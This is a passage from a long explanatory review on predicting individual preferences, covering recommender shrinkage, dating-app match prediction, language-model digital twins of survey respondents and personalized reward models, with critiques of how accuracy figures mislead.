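With k = 10, five ratings get a weight of one third, ten get one half, and 90 get nine tenths. If Ana's five ratings of slow films average 0.6 stars above expectation, the best estimate of her liking for slow films is 0.2 stars. "Noise" here includes everything that makes her like one slow film more than another, so k can be large even for someone who rates consistently.

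Koren gives this formula for simple estimates of the biases, with k = 10 for customers and k = 25 for films. He chose these values by testing them on ratings kept out of training. The average customer had about 208 ratings, which gives a weight of 95%. There is less evidence for a narrower taste. If Ana has rated only two Korean horror films and k is again 10, her apparent liking for them gets a weight of 17%.

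The formula gives much less weight to a person's past choices of partners. In the 43-country survey of ideals, individual differences in how much a typical trait mattered explained about 3% of the variance in people's feelings. Treating the other 97% as noise makes k about 32. If a program has data on how ambitious Ana's three past partners were and how she felt about each, the formula gives her apparent taste for ambition a weight of 3/35, less than a tenth. She would need 32 partners for that weight to reach one half. Subtracting general popularity first would lower k somewhat, but hardly enough to make three partners informative.

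When the weight is low, the best prediction is close to popularity. *Reading Position Is the Baseline to Beat* (2026) tested this on the sentences that readers highlight in texts. A program that had seen between one and five of a new reader's highlights looked for earlier readers who had marked similar passages. It was no better at predicting the new reader's later highlights than a count of how many people had marked each sentence. Even after one highlight, the similar readers were slightly better guides than an equal number of random readers, so that highlight contained some personal information, but not enough to make up for ignoring everyone else.

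A better algorithm can learn more from the same record of choices. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 8.5 million Netflix subscribers received either a frozen version of the recommender or one with 60 days of improvements. The improved version increased viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, but the most obscure titles gained little. The researchers' explanation is that a recommender suggests hits when it has weak evidence about a less popular title, and that there is still too little data on the most obscure titles.

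### Learning which faces someone likes

People's tastes in faces overlap strongly, so a record of one person's past ratings adds less to a prediction. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, used data from 2,501 people who each rated the attractiveness of the same 102 faces. The average ratings correlated at 0.590 with one person's ratings. Adding 20 of that person's ratings raised the correlation to 0.622 for the remaining faces, which increased the variance explained from about 35% to 39%. For faces that were not in the model's training data, the correlation rose from 0.416 to 0.441.

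Personal records added much more for art. Among 553 people who had rated artworks, 100 ratings from each person raised the correlation from 0.432 to 0.575. They differed mainly in whether they preferred abstract or figurative works, and 28% leaned the opposite way from the group as a whole, so a popularity list would mislead them on that dimension. With faces, people mostly gave different weights to the same qualities. But the figures depend on who is rating. When 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, 100 ratings raised the correlation only from 0.473 to 0.508.

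The vectors that Higashi estimated from people's ratings contained hardly any information about who those people were. The vectors explained 71% of the variance in how much people preferred male to female faces. But when they were used to sort raters into four groups by sex and sexual orientation, the result was correct only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. This fits the evidence from twins that background facts are a poor guide to taste in pictures.

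Dating apps have far larger records. Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2015), in *Some like it hot*, used more than 17 million yes-or-no ratings of profile photos from the app Blinq. Women said yes to only 9% of the men, so always guessing "no" for them would be right about 91% of the time. The researchers therefore predicted only the ratings given by men, 45% of which were positive.

| Information about the woman in the photo | Accuracy |
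|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | 54.9% |
| Photo | 75.9% |
| Photo and 10 ratings from other men | 78.7% |
| Photo and 100 ratings from other men | 81.8% |
| Photo and all her available ratings | 83.6% |

These results don't show that the program learned each man's taste, because most of the gain could come from predicting which women are popular. The model included a vector for each man, but Rothe and colleagues did not compare the model with one that used only each woman's average rating.

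*Recommender System for Online Dating Service*, by Brožovský and Petříček, compared personalized and unpersonalized predictions using 11.8 million ratings from a Czech dating site. Predicting that everyone would give a profile its average rating produced an average error of 15.7% of the rating scale. The best personalized method, which used the ratings of people with similar tastes, reduced this to 13.3%. Part of the improvement may have come from accounting for how generously each person rates, because the personalized method used each rater's own average and the other method didn't.

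Their experiment with 111 people avoids this problem, because generosity can't change the order of a list. Each participant rated 150 profiles, then chose between two lists of ten recommendations without knowing how the program had made them. Participants chose the personalized list over the popularity-based list in 64% of comparisons, and the popularity-based list over a random one in 83%. Past ratings therefore contained some information about personal taste in profiles, though much of the recommendations' appeal came from general popularity.

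### When both people have to agree

A dating service also has to predict whether the other person will say yes. In *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2015) estimated this from messages on a Chinese site. They treated two men as having similar interests if they wrote to the same women, and as similarly attractive if the same women wrote to them. Recommendations based on these contacts did better than those based on people's profiles.

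Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, describe how the Japanese service CoupLink combines its predictions. Men usually send the first like there, so for a recommended woman the calculation is

chance of a match = he logs in × he likes her × she logs in × she likes him back

With invented chances of 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.0075. Personal fit can affect only the two chances of liking, which also depend on how popular one person is and how freely the other gives likes. Ranking women by this product sends many men to the same few women, who are popular, often online and quick to return a like.

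Even perfect predictions would not prevent this crowding. To account for it, Sekiya and colleagues assume that a woman with several matches in a day pursues only one of them. If she can expect μ matches, each counts as (1 − e^−μ)/μ of a match. That is 0.79 at μ = 0.5 and 0.32 at μ = 3, so a man may do better with someone slightly less likely to like him back but much less in demand.

They then tested a method that limits how much attention recommendations can send to one person. They introduced it around Tokyo and used two other regions for comparison. The method spread likes more evenly but had no clear effect on the overall chance of a match. That chance rose when the researchers excluded the busiest 0.1% of daily records, but a result that depends on an exclusion is less certain. A "match" was only a mutual like that allowed two people to exchange messages. The experiment tested how to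 distribute recommendations, so it can't show how much of the original predictions came from personal fit.

### Which problems more data would solve

Data from more people could partly make up for the shortage of relationships. *A Statistical Interpretation of Multi-Item Rating and Recommendation Problems* (2025) fits a model that similarly multiplies two people's characteristics to 1,656 speed-dating ratings, compared with Netflix's 100 million ratings. Records from millions of daters could reveal which dimensions matter and how strongly. A program would then have to learn only Ana's position on those dimensions, but it would still have only her three past partners to learn from.

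Dev's position is hard to learn too. Thousands of people can rate the same film, but only a few have dated Dev. An app may have thousands of swipes on his photo, but these measure how people respond to the photo and don't show what he is like as a partner. Researchers also can't repeat Ana's first date with him to find out how much of her liking was luck.

More data would help a service predict whether Dev will agree to meet Ana, but it wouldn't give him time to meet everyone who wants to meet him.

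A larger record of clicks would also do little to predict happiness. A model trained on swipes could predict swipes very well but relationships poorly, just as stated ideals seemed to matter for written profiles but not after a conversation. The dating service would need a different kind of data, such as answers from couples a year later, and it may have other business goals. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) describes a dating recommender designed to keep users on the platform, so two people who fall in love and delete the app would count as a loss.

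Finally, people can choose only from what the system shows them. Suppose an app concludes from Ana's first few swipes that she likes men with beards and then shows her nobody else. Her later swipes, however many she makes, will contain no information about how she responds to clean-shaven men. Recommendations also influence what people choose. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that recommending a title to an average Netflix user roughly triples the chance that the user watches it, so a program that ignores this effect will treat some of the viewing it caused as evidence of the user's taste.

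The remedy is to show some options at random and record the responses. If k is 10, showing Ana ten randomly chosen clean-shaven men would give her responses to them a weight of one half.

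## Language models that stand in for individual people

A streaming service can predict how Ana will rate a film only if other people have already rated it. A language model doesn't need those ratings. A researcher can turn it into a digital twin of Ana by giving it a description of her, then ask it a question nobody has answered. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) mention that digital twins could act as agents that negotiate, work or date on someone's behalf.

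### How researchers build and test a twin

The usual method is to put information about the person into the prompt, followed by the question. The information may be a few facts such as age and political party, several hundred earlier survey answers, the transcript of an interview, or the person's social media posts. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses interviews that are already public. The model doesn't change, so it can answer as a different person in each prompt.

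The other method is fine-tuning, in which researchers train the model further on many people's data paired with their answers to the questions of interest. They then give the model a new person's data and have it predict that person's answers. This usually works better, but only for questions that many people have already answered.

The format of the information also affects accuracy. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from a German household survey and compared a written summary of each person with the full list of questions and answers. When they used all the data, the full list gave more accurate twins with every model, but it was nearly three times as long. The summaries lost detail, such as how strongly a person had answered. One woman chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. In her summary, this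 became simply that she does not get annoyed.

Researchers test a twin by having it predict answers they have withheld from it, and its accuracy depends heavily on which answers they withhold. If the prompt includes the fact that Ana goes to church every week, predicting whether she prays is much easier than predicting whether she likes horror films.

### Two-hour interviews with a thousand people

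In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life story and their views on current issues. The participants then took the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion, family and work, along with a personality test and some games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that were also in the interview, which left 150.

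The original twins used GPT-4o, but the latest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last column in this table shows normalised accuracy, which is each accuracy divided by people's agreement with their own earlier answers.

| Source of the predictions | Answers matched exactly | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 |
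| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 0.95 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Always giving the most common answer achieves a normalised accuracy of 0.75 without any information about the person, so the 0.92 should be compared with that baseline. The twins with interviews and survey answers gained 13.5 of the 20.2 points between the baseline and people's own consistency, or about two thirds. Even that may overstate their performance, because the noise ceiling calculation implies that a perfect predictor could reach as much as 89% here. The twins would then have gained only 45% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

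Demographic facts added about one point to the baseline, and people's short descriptions of themselves added even less. Two-hour interviews added ten points, and most of that gain remained when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, which lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the full transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered it only to 68.7%, so the twins' accuracy came mostly from the facts people mentioned and hardly at all from how they spoke.

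In the interviews, people directly answer about one in ten of the scored survey questions and give a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. These predictions do use personal information, but they involve working out people's circumstances more than their tastes.

Fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model whose weights are public, from 69.0% to 75.2%. When the researchers fine-tuned it on demographic facts alone, it reached only 62.2%, so training on the answers of hundreds of other people helped little without detailed information about the person being predicted. A conventional decision-tree method, trained on demographics and survey answers, scored 72.6%, almost exactly the same as the best twins without fine-tuning.

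Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

### Accurate predictions that distinguish nobody

High accuracy doesn't show that a twin captures anything particular to the person. In this invented example, six people rate a film from 1 to 7 and two programs predict their ratings. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of 6, the largest possible error, so near misses get credit.

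| | Actual rating | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Bea | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Cora | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Emil | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Finn | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| *Average error* | | 1 | 1 |
| *Accuracy* | | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| *Correlation with actual ratings* | | 0 | 1.00 |

Program A predicts the group's exact average for everyone. (A correlation with a constant is undefined, but researchers usually count it as zero.) Program B predicts a point too high for everyone but ranks all six people correctly. The two programs are equally accurate, but only Program B could help someone with a spare ticket decide whom to invite.

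Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 survey back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news article or apply for a job. Each person's digital twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about personality, thinking skills and economic choices.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
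|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of additional answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, which was not statistically significant. They helped tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 explains only about 4% of the variance, compared with 2% for demographics. The model with no personal information has a correlation above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

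An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering 50 gives an accuracy of 0.75 if people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100. Accuracy can also rise only slightly when predictions improve a lot. On a question about how much people felt a lack of control, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

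The money games in the study by Park and colleagues show how misleading a low error can be. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the twins with interviews and survey answers did slightly worse, at 0.29. The fine-tuned model did better, at 0.24, not far from the 0.21 by which people differed from their own earlier choices. But it achieved this by giving almost everyone the same answer. (The average is not the best constant guess when the score is the absolute error. The median is.)

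A correlation can also mislead if researchers calculate it across questions for one person. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a program that predicts the average personality for everyone will correlate highly with almost anyone's profile. Twins given only demographic facts had an average correlation of 0.73 with people's profiles across the five traits, but their error was the same as if they had predicted the average for everyone. In the earlier GPT-4o version, the interview twins had a correlation of 0.77 when calculated across traits for each person, but only 0.48 when calculated across people for each trait.

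### Realistic answers and good predictions

Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which they count as a distortion. The reduced variation is a distortion if the aim is to simulate a population, but good predictions about individuals should vary less than the real answers, because predictions based on weak evidence should stay close to the average.

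Let r be the correlation between predictions and answers, and s the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the answers. If the average is right,

variance explained = 2rs − s²

The share of variance explained is highest, at r², when s equals r. With a correlation of 0.2, the best predictions would have a fifth of the spread of people's answers and explain 4% of the variance. Twins with the same correlation but as much spread as people's answers would score −60%, far worse than guessing the average for everyone.

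A developer therefore has to choose between twins that look like a real crowd and twins that predict each person in it as accurately as possible. For the second purpose, the developer can shrink the realistic twins' answers towards the average, which changes neither the order of the people nor the correlation.

### Why some twins tell people apart better than others

The correlations in other studies are much higher than 0.197. For survey questions with ordered options, Park and colleagues report a correlation across people of 0.64 for their best twins without fine-tuning, compared with 0.76 when the same people answered again. The type of correlation they use tends to be somewhat higher than the ordinary kind. Kinzinger and Hartmann reached 0.590 with 500 people from the German survey. Their most accurate twins scored 78.8%, compared with about 65% for a model with no personal information.

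The difference probably comes mostly from how closely the held-out questions resemble the information in the prompt. The American survey has seven questions about when abortion should be legal, and a twin predicting one of them could see the person's answers to the other six. In an early analysis of 100 participants, GPT-4o twins built from survey answers scored 64.3% when the researchers hid only the target question. Accuracy fell to 60.2% when the researchers hid the whole block of related questions, close to the accuracy of guessing the most common answer to each question.

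The German study split its questions at random, so it has the same problem. About two thirds of the 183 held-out questions were about migration, housing, employment or income, and only seven were about attitudes, values or personality. Someone's rent and job title may reveal a good deal about their income. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that their survey contains more information that distinguishes individuals than the personality and thinking tests in Twin-2K-500. That may be true, but it is also easier to infer one of a person's circumstances from others than to infer their reaction to a new article or product.

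Models predicted better when given more of a person's answers. For one model, going from demographic facts to all 766 available answers raised the correlation from 0.265 to 0.504 and accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%. The gain was largest, at 8.6 points, on questions where a model with no personal information did badly, and only 2.2 points on the easiest third. Choosing the questions on which people differed most worked no better than choosing at random. The number of answers seems to have mattered more than which ones were chosen, though the researchers didn't test picking the answers most relevant to each new question.

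The language model doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low correlations in the 19 new studies. Peng and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, on other participants' answers to the same new questions. Even with 650 people in the training data, its correlation stayed below 0.29, or about 8% of the variance. The twins, which had no answers to the new questions, did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people. That is useful to researchers who haven't collected such answers, but it also suggests that 500 answers about personality and thinking leave out most of what determines how people react to something new. Some of the unexplained variance must be noise in people's answers.

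### Personality from Facebook posts

People's own writing might reveal what standard questions miss. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested this with 125 Facebook users who had taken a personality test. The researchers gave four models each user's posts, typically about 870 words in total, and had them fill in a 60-item questionnaire as that user. They compared the results with those the same models produced without any posts.

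The posts did not consistently help. For openness, they reduced GPT-4's average error from 0.58 to 0.50 points on a five-point scale, but Gemma and Llama, two smaller models, had an error of 0.47 without any posts. The users' scores had a standard deviation of 0.62, so if they follow a bell curve, guessing the group's average for everyone would also give an error of about 0.50.

GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest real openness scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest quarter. The median real score was 4.25 out of 5, so a program that rated nearly everyone as very open would produce the same pattern, with the largest errors for the people who differ most from the rest.

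The exceptions were GPT-4, which used the posts more successfully for agreeableness, and Llama and Mistral, which did so for conscientiousness in parts of the range. Longer texts did not steadily reduce the error. Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models the users' true trait scores instead of their posts. GPT-4 could then answer convincingly for people with low, medium and high extraversion or neuroticism, but the other three models still tended to give average answers for many of the more unusual people. These three models therefore had trouble using personality information as well as inferring it from posts.

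The study tested GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and three small models that are also outdated. It is better evidence that average errors can hide a lack of personal information than of what current models can infer from someone's writing.

### Whether newer models help

Newer models score higher. Park and colleagues gave several OpenAI models the same interviews with 50 participants and the same instructions. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which reached 70%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same accuracy on those participants. Small models improved faster, narrowing the gap with their full-size counterparts from 6.8 points for GPT-4o mini to 1.2 points for GPT-6 Luna.

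But a higher score may come from better knowledge of people in general. The GPT-4o figures for interviews in this table are averages of the published scores for men and women.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| *Gain from interview and survey answers* | *12.1 points* | *12.4 points* |

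Claude Opus 5.5 scored about four points higher than GPT-4o, whatever information the models had. With only demographic facts, GPT-4o did worse than always giving the most common answer (59.3%), and Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better. Most of the progress seems to be in predicting what a typical person would answer, since the benefit of detailed personal information barely changed. The instructions differed between the two versions, so this comparison is approximate.

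In the 19 new studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. The highest correlation for any version was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with a setting that makes its answers less random. Letting a model reason before it answers may help it tell people apart slightly better. In the German study, reasoning raised the average correlation by 0.07 for Qwen 3 and 0.04 for Gemma 4, but not for Ministral 3, and it hardly changed accuracy.

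When several models score about the same using the same interview transcript, better interview questions are likely to help more than a better model, because no model can infer a preference from a transcript that contains no evidence of it.

### Earlier ratings and personal taste

The most direct evidence about a person's reactions is how they reacted to similar things before. In a study of messages about quitting smoking, Han and colleagues gave language-model twins seven of each person's ten ratings, along with facts about that person, and had them predict the other three. The best twins matched 45% to 49% of the answers. Language models without the earlier ratings matched at most 39%, even with the same personal facts, and conventional methods matched at most 38%.

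This is good evidence that seven ratings contain information that age, smoking habits and motivation to quit do not. It is weaker evidence that language models use that information better than other methods do, because the conventional methods were given only personal characteristics. A fair comparison would have given them the seven ratings too.

The result also doesn't show that the twins learned which messages suit which people. If Ana rated all seven earlier messages "very good", a twin that predicts "very good" for the next three may well be right, but this reflects only her tendency to rate generously, the actor effect. Han and colleagues note that some people favour the ends of a rating scale and others the middle. The simplest check would be to compare the twins with a program that repeats each person's most common earlier rating, but they don't report this comparison. They also had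 the models pick out the best messages, and the picks had higher average ratings than random ones. A model with no personal information could pass this test by picking messages that are popular overall.

The other studies are even further from testing personal taste, since they cover opinions, personality, games and the facts of people's lives. Some of the 164 outcomes in the study by Peng and colleagues are preferences or judgments of content, but the researchers scored each outcome separately. A correlation across people on one item can come from some people rating more generously than others, just as a correlation across items for one person can come from some items being more popular. Only a test that removes both effects would measure idiosyncratic preference, and none of these studies reports one.

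Abstract paintings would be a good subject for such a test, because each person's taste in them is consistent but tastes differ widely between people. Researchers could give a twin 50 of Ana's ratings, have it predict her ratings of 50 other paintings, and subtract her average rating and each painting's popularity from both sets. They could compare the result with a latent-factor model that uses the same 50 ratings, and have Ana rate the paintings again to estimate the noise ceiling. The twin would be most likely to outperform the latent-factor model on a newly finished painting, for which that model has no ratings to learn from.

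## Training assistants on individual users' preferences

While a digital twin predicts what Ana would answer, an assistant has to give her answers she will like, so its developers need to predict which responses people prefer. They usually show people two responses to the same request, record which one they choose, and train a reward model to give higher scores to the chosen responses. They then train the assistant to produce responses with high scores, so it will not learn differences between users that the reward model fails to capture.

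### How pooled training hides disagreement

The standard reward model turns two scores into a probability with a logistic function:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted chance that a user picks the higher-scoring of two responses is 73% when the scores differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. Because only the difference matters, someone who likes every response can make the same choices as someone who dislikes them all. Comparisons therefore remove the actor effect, a person's general tendency to rate generously or harshly, but they don't remove the effect of popularity, since nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one.

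Suppose Ana likes brief answers and Bea likes detailed ones. For one pair of responses, the brief one is worth 2 points more to Ana and 2 points less to Bea, so Ana picks it 88% of the time and Bea 12%. A pooled model has to use the same score difference, d, for both women. If a share f of all the choices favour the brief response and P(d) is the chance the formula gives, training maximizes

f × ln P(d) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − P(d))

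The derivative is f − P(d), so d is best when the predicted chance, P(d), equals f. Here f is 50%, so the best d is zero. The pooled model therefore scores the two responses equally and predicts a user's choice correctly half the time, while a model given the user's identity could be correct 88% of the time.

Two people who had no preference and chose by tossing a coin would produce the same pooled data. Asking again would reveal the difference, because Ana and Bea would each repeat their choice 79% of the time and the coin-tossers only 50%. Recording who made each choice would also help, because Ana probably favours brief answers to other requests too. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data.

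Uneven splits in users' preferences do more harm. If 70% of users are like Ana and 30% are like Bea, the brief response wins 65% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. An assistant trained to maximize that score would give brief answers to everyone, including the 30% who don't want them.

### Adding information about the user

One remedy is to give each user a vector, as recommender systems do. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), one part of the program estimates the vector and its uncertainty from a few of the user's comparisons. Another part scores each response using its text and the vector. A new user has to make some comparisons first, and the program can pick the most informative ones. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a step that gives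 the vector more influence when the evidence about the user is stronger.

Another approach combines a few shared reward functions using different weights for each user. Suppose there are two functions, one that scores detail and one that scores warmth. Response A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and response B scores 0.5 for detail and 1 for warmth. Bea's weights are 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, so A is worth 2 to her and B is worth 1, which gives a 73% chance that she prefers A. Ana's weights are −1 for detail and 1 for warmth, so A is worth −2 to her and B is worth 0.5, which gives an 8% chance that she prefers A.

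*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) finds such functions by splitting a table of users and response pairs into user weights and pair scores, then training a model to predict the pair scores from the text. For a new user, *LoRe* (2025) keeps the shared functions fixed and learns only the weights, which takes a handful of comparisons. It doesn't allow negative weights, so it would need a separate function for brevity to represent Ana. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) allow negative weights in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They also split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, so they can delete the deviation and measure how much accuracy it contributed.

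A developer can also skip the vectors and paste a few of a user's past comparisons into a language model's prompt, which requires no training. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also has the model write a profile of the user. The model guesses why the user chose each response, and a program keeps the explanations that best predict some of the user's other choices. The model turns these into a short persona, and the program adds the most informative past choices as examples. Unlike a vector, this profile is something users can read and correct.

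Long-term memory does not require comparisons between responses. The assistant stores facts and requests from earlier conversations and retrieves those that seem relevant to a new one. A new user only has to keep using the assistant, but an ordinary conversation seldom shows which of two responses the person would have preferred. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that a program using only a person's history matched the best of the methods that learn from comparisons. However, the test measured how many words a response shared with a reference text for that user, and nobody chose between the responses.

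### Tests on real users' choices

Several recent tests use choices that real people made. Ryan and colleagues used choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two unnamed chatbots, and from PRISM, a study with participants in 75 countries. Eldagla and colleagues used PRISM and Community Alignment, the dataset released with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of a popular Chinese assistant. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT, and some of the responses drew on their own memory profiles.

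| Test | People | Data on each person | Accuracy without personal data | Accuracy with it | Human consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 131 | 7 choices | 71.5% | 72.2% | Not measured |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM | 723 | 22 choices | 63.5% | 64.0% | Not measured |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 200 | 225 choices | 67.0% | 67.0% | Not measured |
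| Hong and colleagues | 800 pairs | Seven-part profile | 76.9% | 81.9% | 82.7% (other people) |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 87 | Nine memories per question | 67.0% | 72.8% | 73.9% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, simulated users | 60 | 240 choices | 52.2% | 91.1% | 100% by design |

The numbers of choices are medians, except for the simulated users, and include the choices held back for testing.

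Ryan and colleagues found that adding written personas to their largest pooled reward model raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, well within the margin of error. Personas and examples helped more when a language model judged the responses without being trained for the task. With a mid-sized model on Chatbot Arena, they raised accuracy from 54% to 62%, but a pooled reward model of the same size reached 68%. The researchers had kept only response pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed, so untrained judges were bound to start near 50%.

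Each additional past choice, up to 15, raised the untrained judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena by about 0.8 points. But the personas were not very specific to their owners. PRISM participants had described what they wanted from a chatbot, and another language model checked whether each persona matched its owner's description. The best personas matched 56% of the time, but they also matched a random other participant's description about 46% of the time.

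Eldagla and colleagues had far more choices per person in Community Alignment, yet removing the personal part of their model changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Removing it made no difference even for users with at least 250 comparisons. For 60 new users, learning a personal adjustment from 5 to 50 comparisons was never more accurate than using the shared weights, and with five comparisons it was about a point less accurate.

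A method that can't detect personal preferences would produce the same result, so the researchers also tested their method on data with planted preferences. When they added two opposite preferences to the PRISM responses and assigned each user one of them, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong, simple preferences, but real tastes may be weaker or depend on the request. For example, someone may want brief recipes and long explanations of history, which a single weight for brevity can't represent.

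According to the study, *LoRe* had also seemed so accurate because of a formatting error. Its published code stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could use the punctuation to identify the chosen response, and was right about 98% of the time. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell to about 59%.

### A profile that helped, and what strangers could see without it

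Hong and colleagues' result looks like the best evidence for personalization. Their profile covers a user's age group, type of device, life stage, region, schooling, how heavily they use the assistant, and how often they click like or dislike. The profile raised accuracy by five points overall, but all of the gain came from two of the four kinds of response pair in the test. Accuracy rose from 62% to 76% where the better response suited the user's style, and from 78.5% to 84.5% where it respected a long-term preference. The profile did not improve accuracy when the choice depended on the user's current situation or needs.

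But ten annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses predicted the users' choices 82.7% of the time, and 80.7% of the time for pairs about style. So people who knew nothing else about the users did at least as well as the model with the profile. The profile may mainly have helped the model make judgments of style that any human reader could make. The 82.7% figure is also not a noise ceiling, because nobody retested the users.

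*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does include a retest. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days after their first answers and preferred the same response 68% of the time, or 74% when their first preference had been strong. The model was tested only on strong preferences and scored 72.8%, which the paper describes as approaching human consistency. By the earlier arithmetic for two-option questions, 74% consistency puts the ceiling between 74% and 85%, so the model may have more room to improve than that description suggests. The ceiling is very uncertain, however, because only 46 of the repeated comparisons involved strong preferences.

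That model applies one set of weights to everybody, so it doesn't learn anyone's individual taste. The researchers tested it on people whose choices were not in its training data. Its two most influential features were whether one response had more headings and whether it was longer. The model adds a general rule about when people want an assistant to use stored information about them.

### Preferences that researchers wrote themselves

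Other benchmarks contain no choices by the users. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,830 questions, each from a different person, with a list of points that a good answer for that person should cover. A language model wrote one answer that covered the points and one that deliberately avoided them, and the benchmark treats the first as the one the person prefers. The best reward model picked the first answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic, without any data about the person.

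If the two answers differ only in how well they suit the person, a model with no personal data should score 50%. Human raters gave the "preferred" answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others about 4.4, so ordinary quality probably accounts for some of the difference. Ma and colleagues also found that pasting a person's past questions into the reward model's prompt made it less accurate. Training another model to turn those questions into a list of likely requirements restored the reward model's accuracy and often raised it above the original score.

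*PersonaFeedback* (2025) trained a reward model on pairs of responses, one written with a persona and one without, and always labelled the one with the persona as better. A model trained this way learns to recognize personalization, whether or not people want it.

Users often don't prefer responses that draw on an assistant's memories of them. Under ordinary instructions, the 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the response that used memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without them in 41.9%, and saw no difference in the rest. When the assistant was told to bring in personal details wherever possible, participants preferred the response without memories by 49.3% to 34.6%. The researchers had picked questions where memory changed the response most, so the average effect in everyday use is probably smaller. Participants favoured the personalized responses from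 GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 but strongly disliked those from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Automatic judges made the opposite mistake and chose responses with memories too often. On the pairs where people had a strong preference, they chose the response with memories 45% of the time, compared with 67% for a language model and 81% for a standard reward model. A developer who relied on either judge would train an assistant to mention Ana's job and hometown more often than she would like.

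Simulated users are still useful for checking whether a method works. The simulated users in the study by Eldagla and colleagues followed fixed weights exactly, and the researchers discarded pairs that a simulated user would have found nearly equal. Real people are least consistent on such pairs, so 91% accuracy on simulated users does not predict the method's accuracy with real ones.

### Demographic facts in place of past choices

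A new user has no record of choices, so developers may start from the user's age, sex or education. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people of how offensive, polite, intimate, positive or safe various texts were. The researchers trained a language model to predict each person's ratings from the text, with or without the person's age, gender, race and education.

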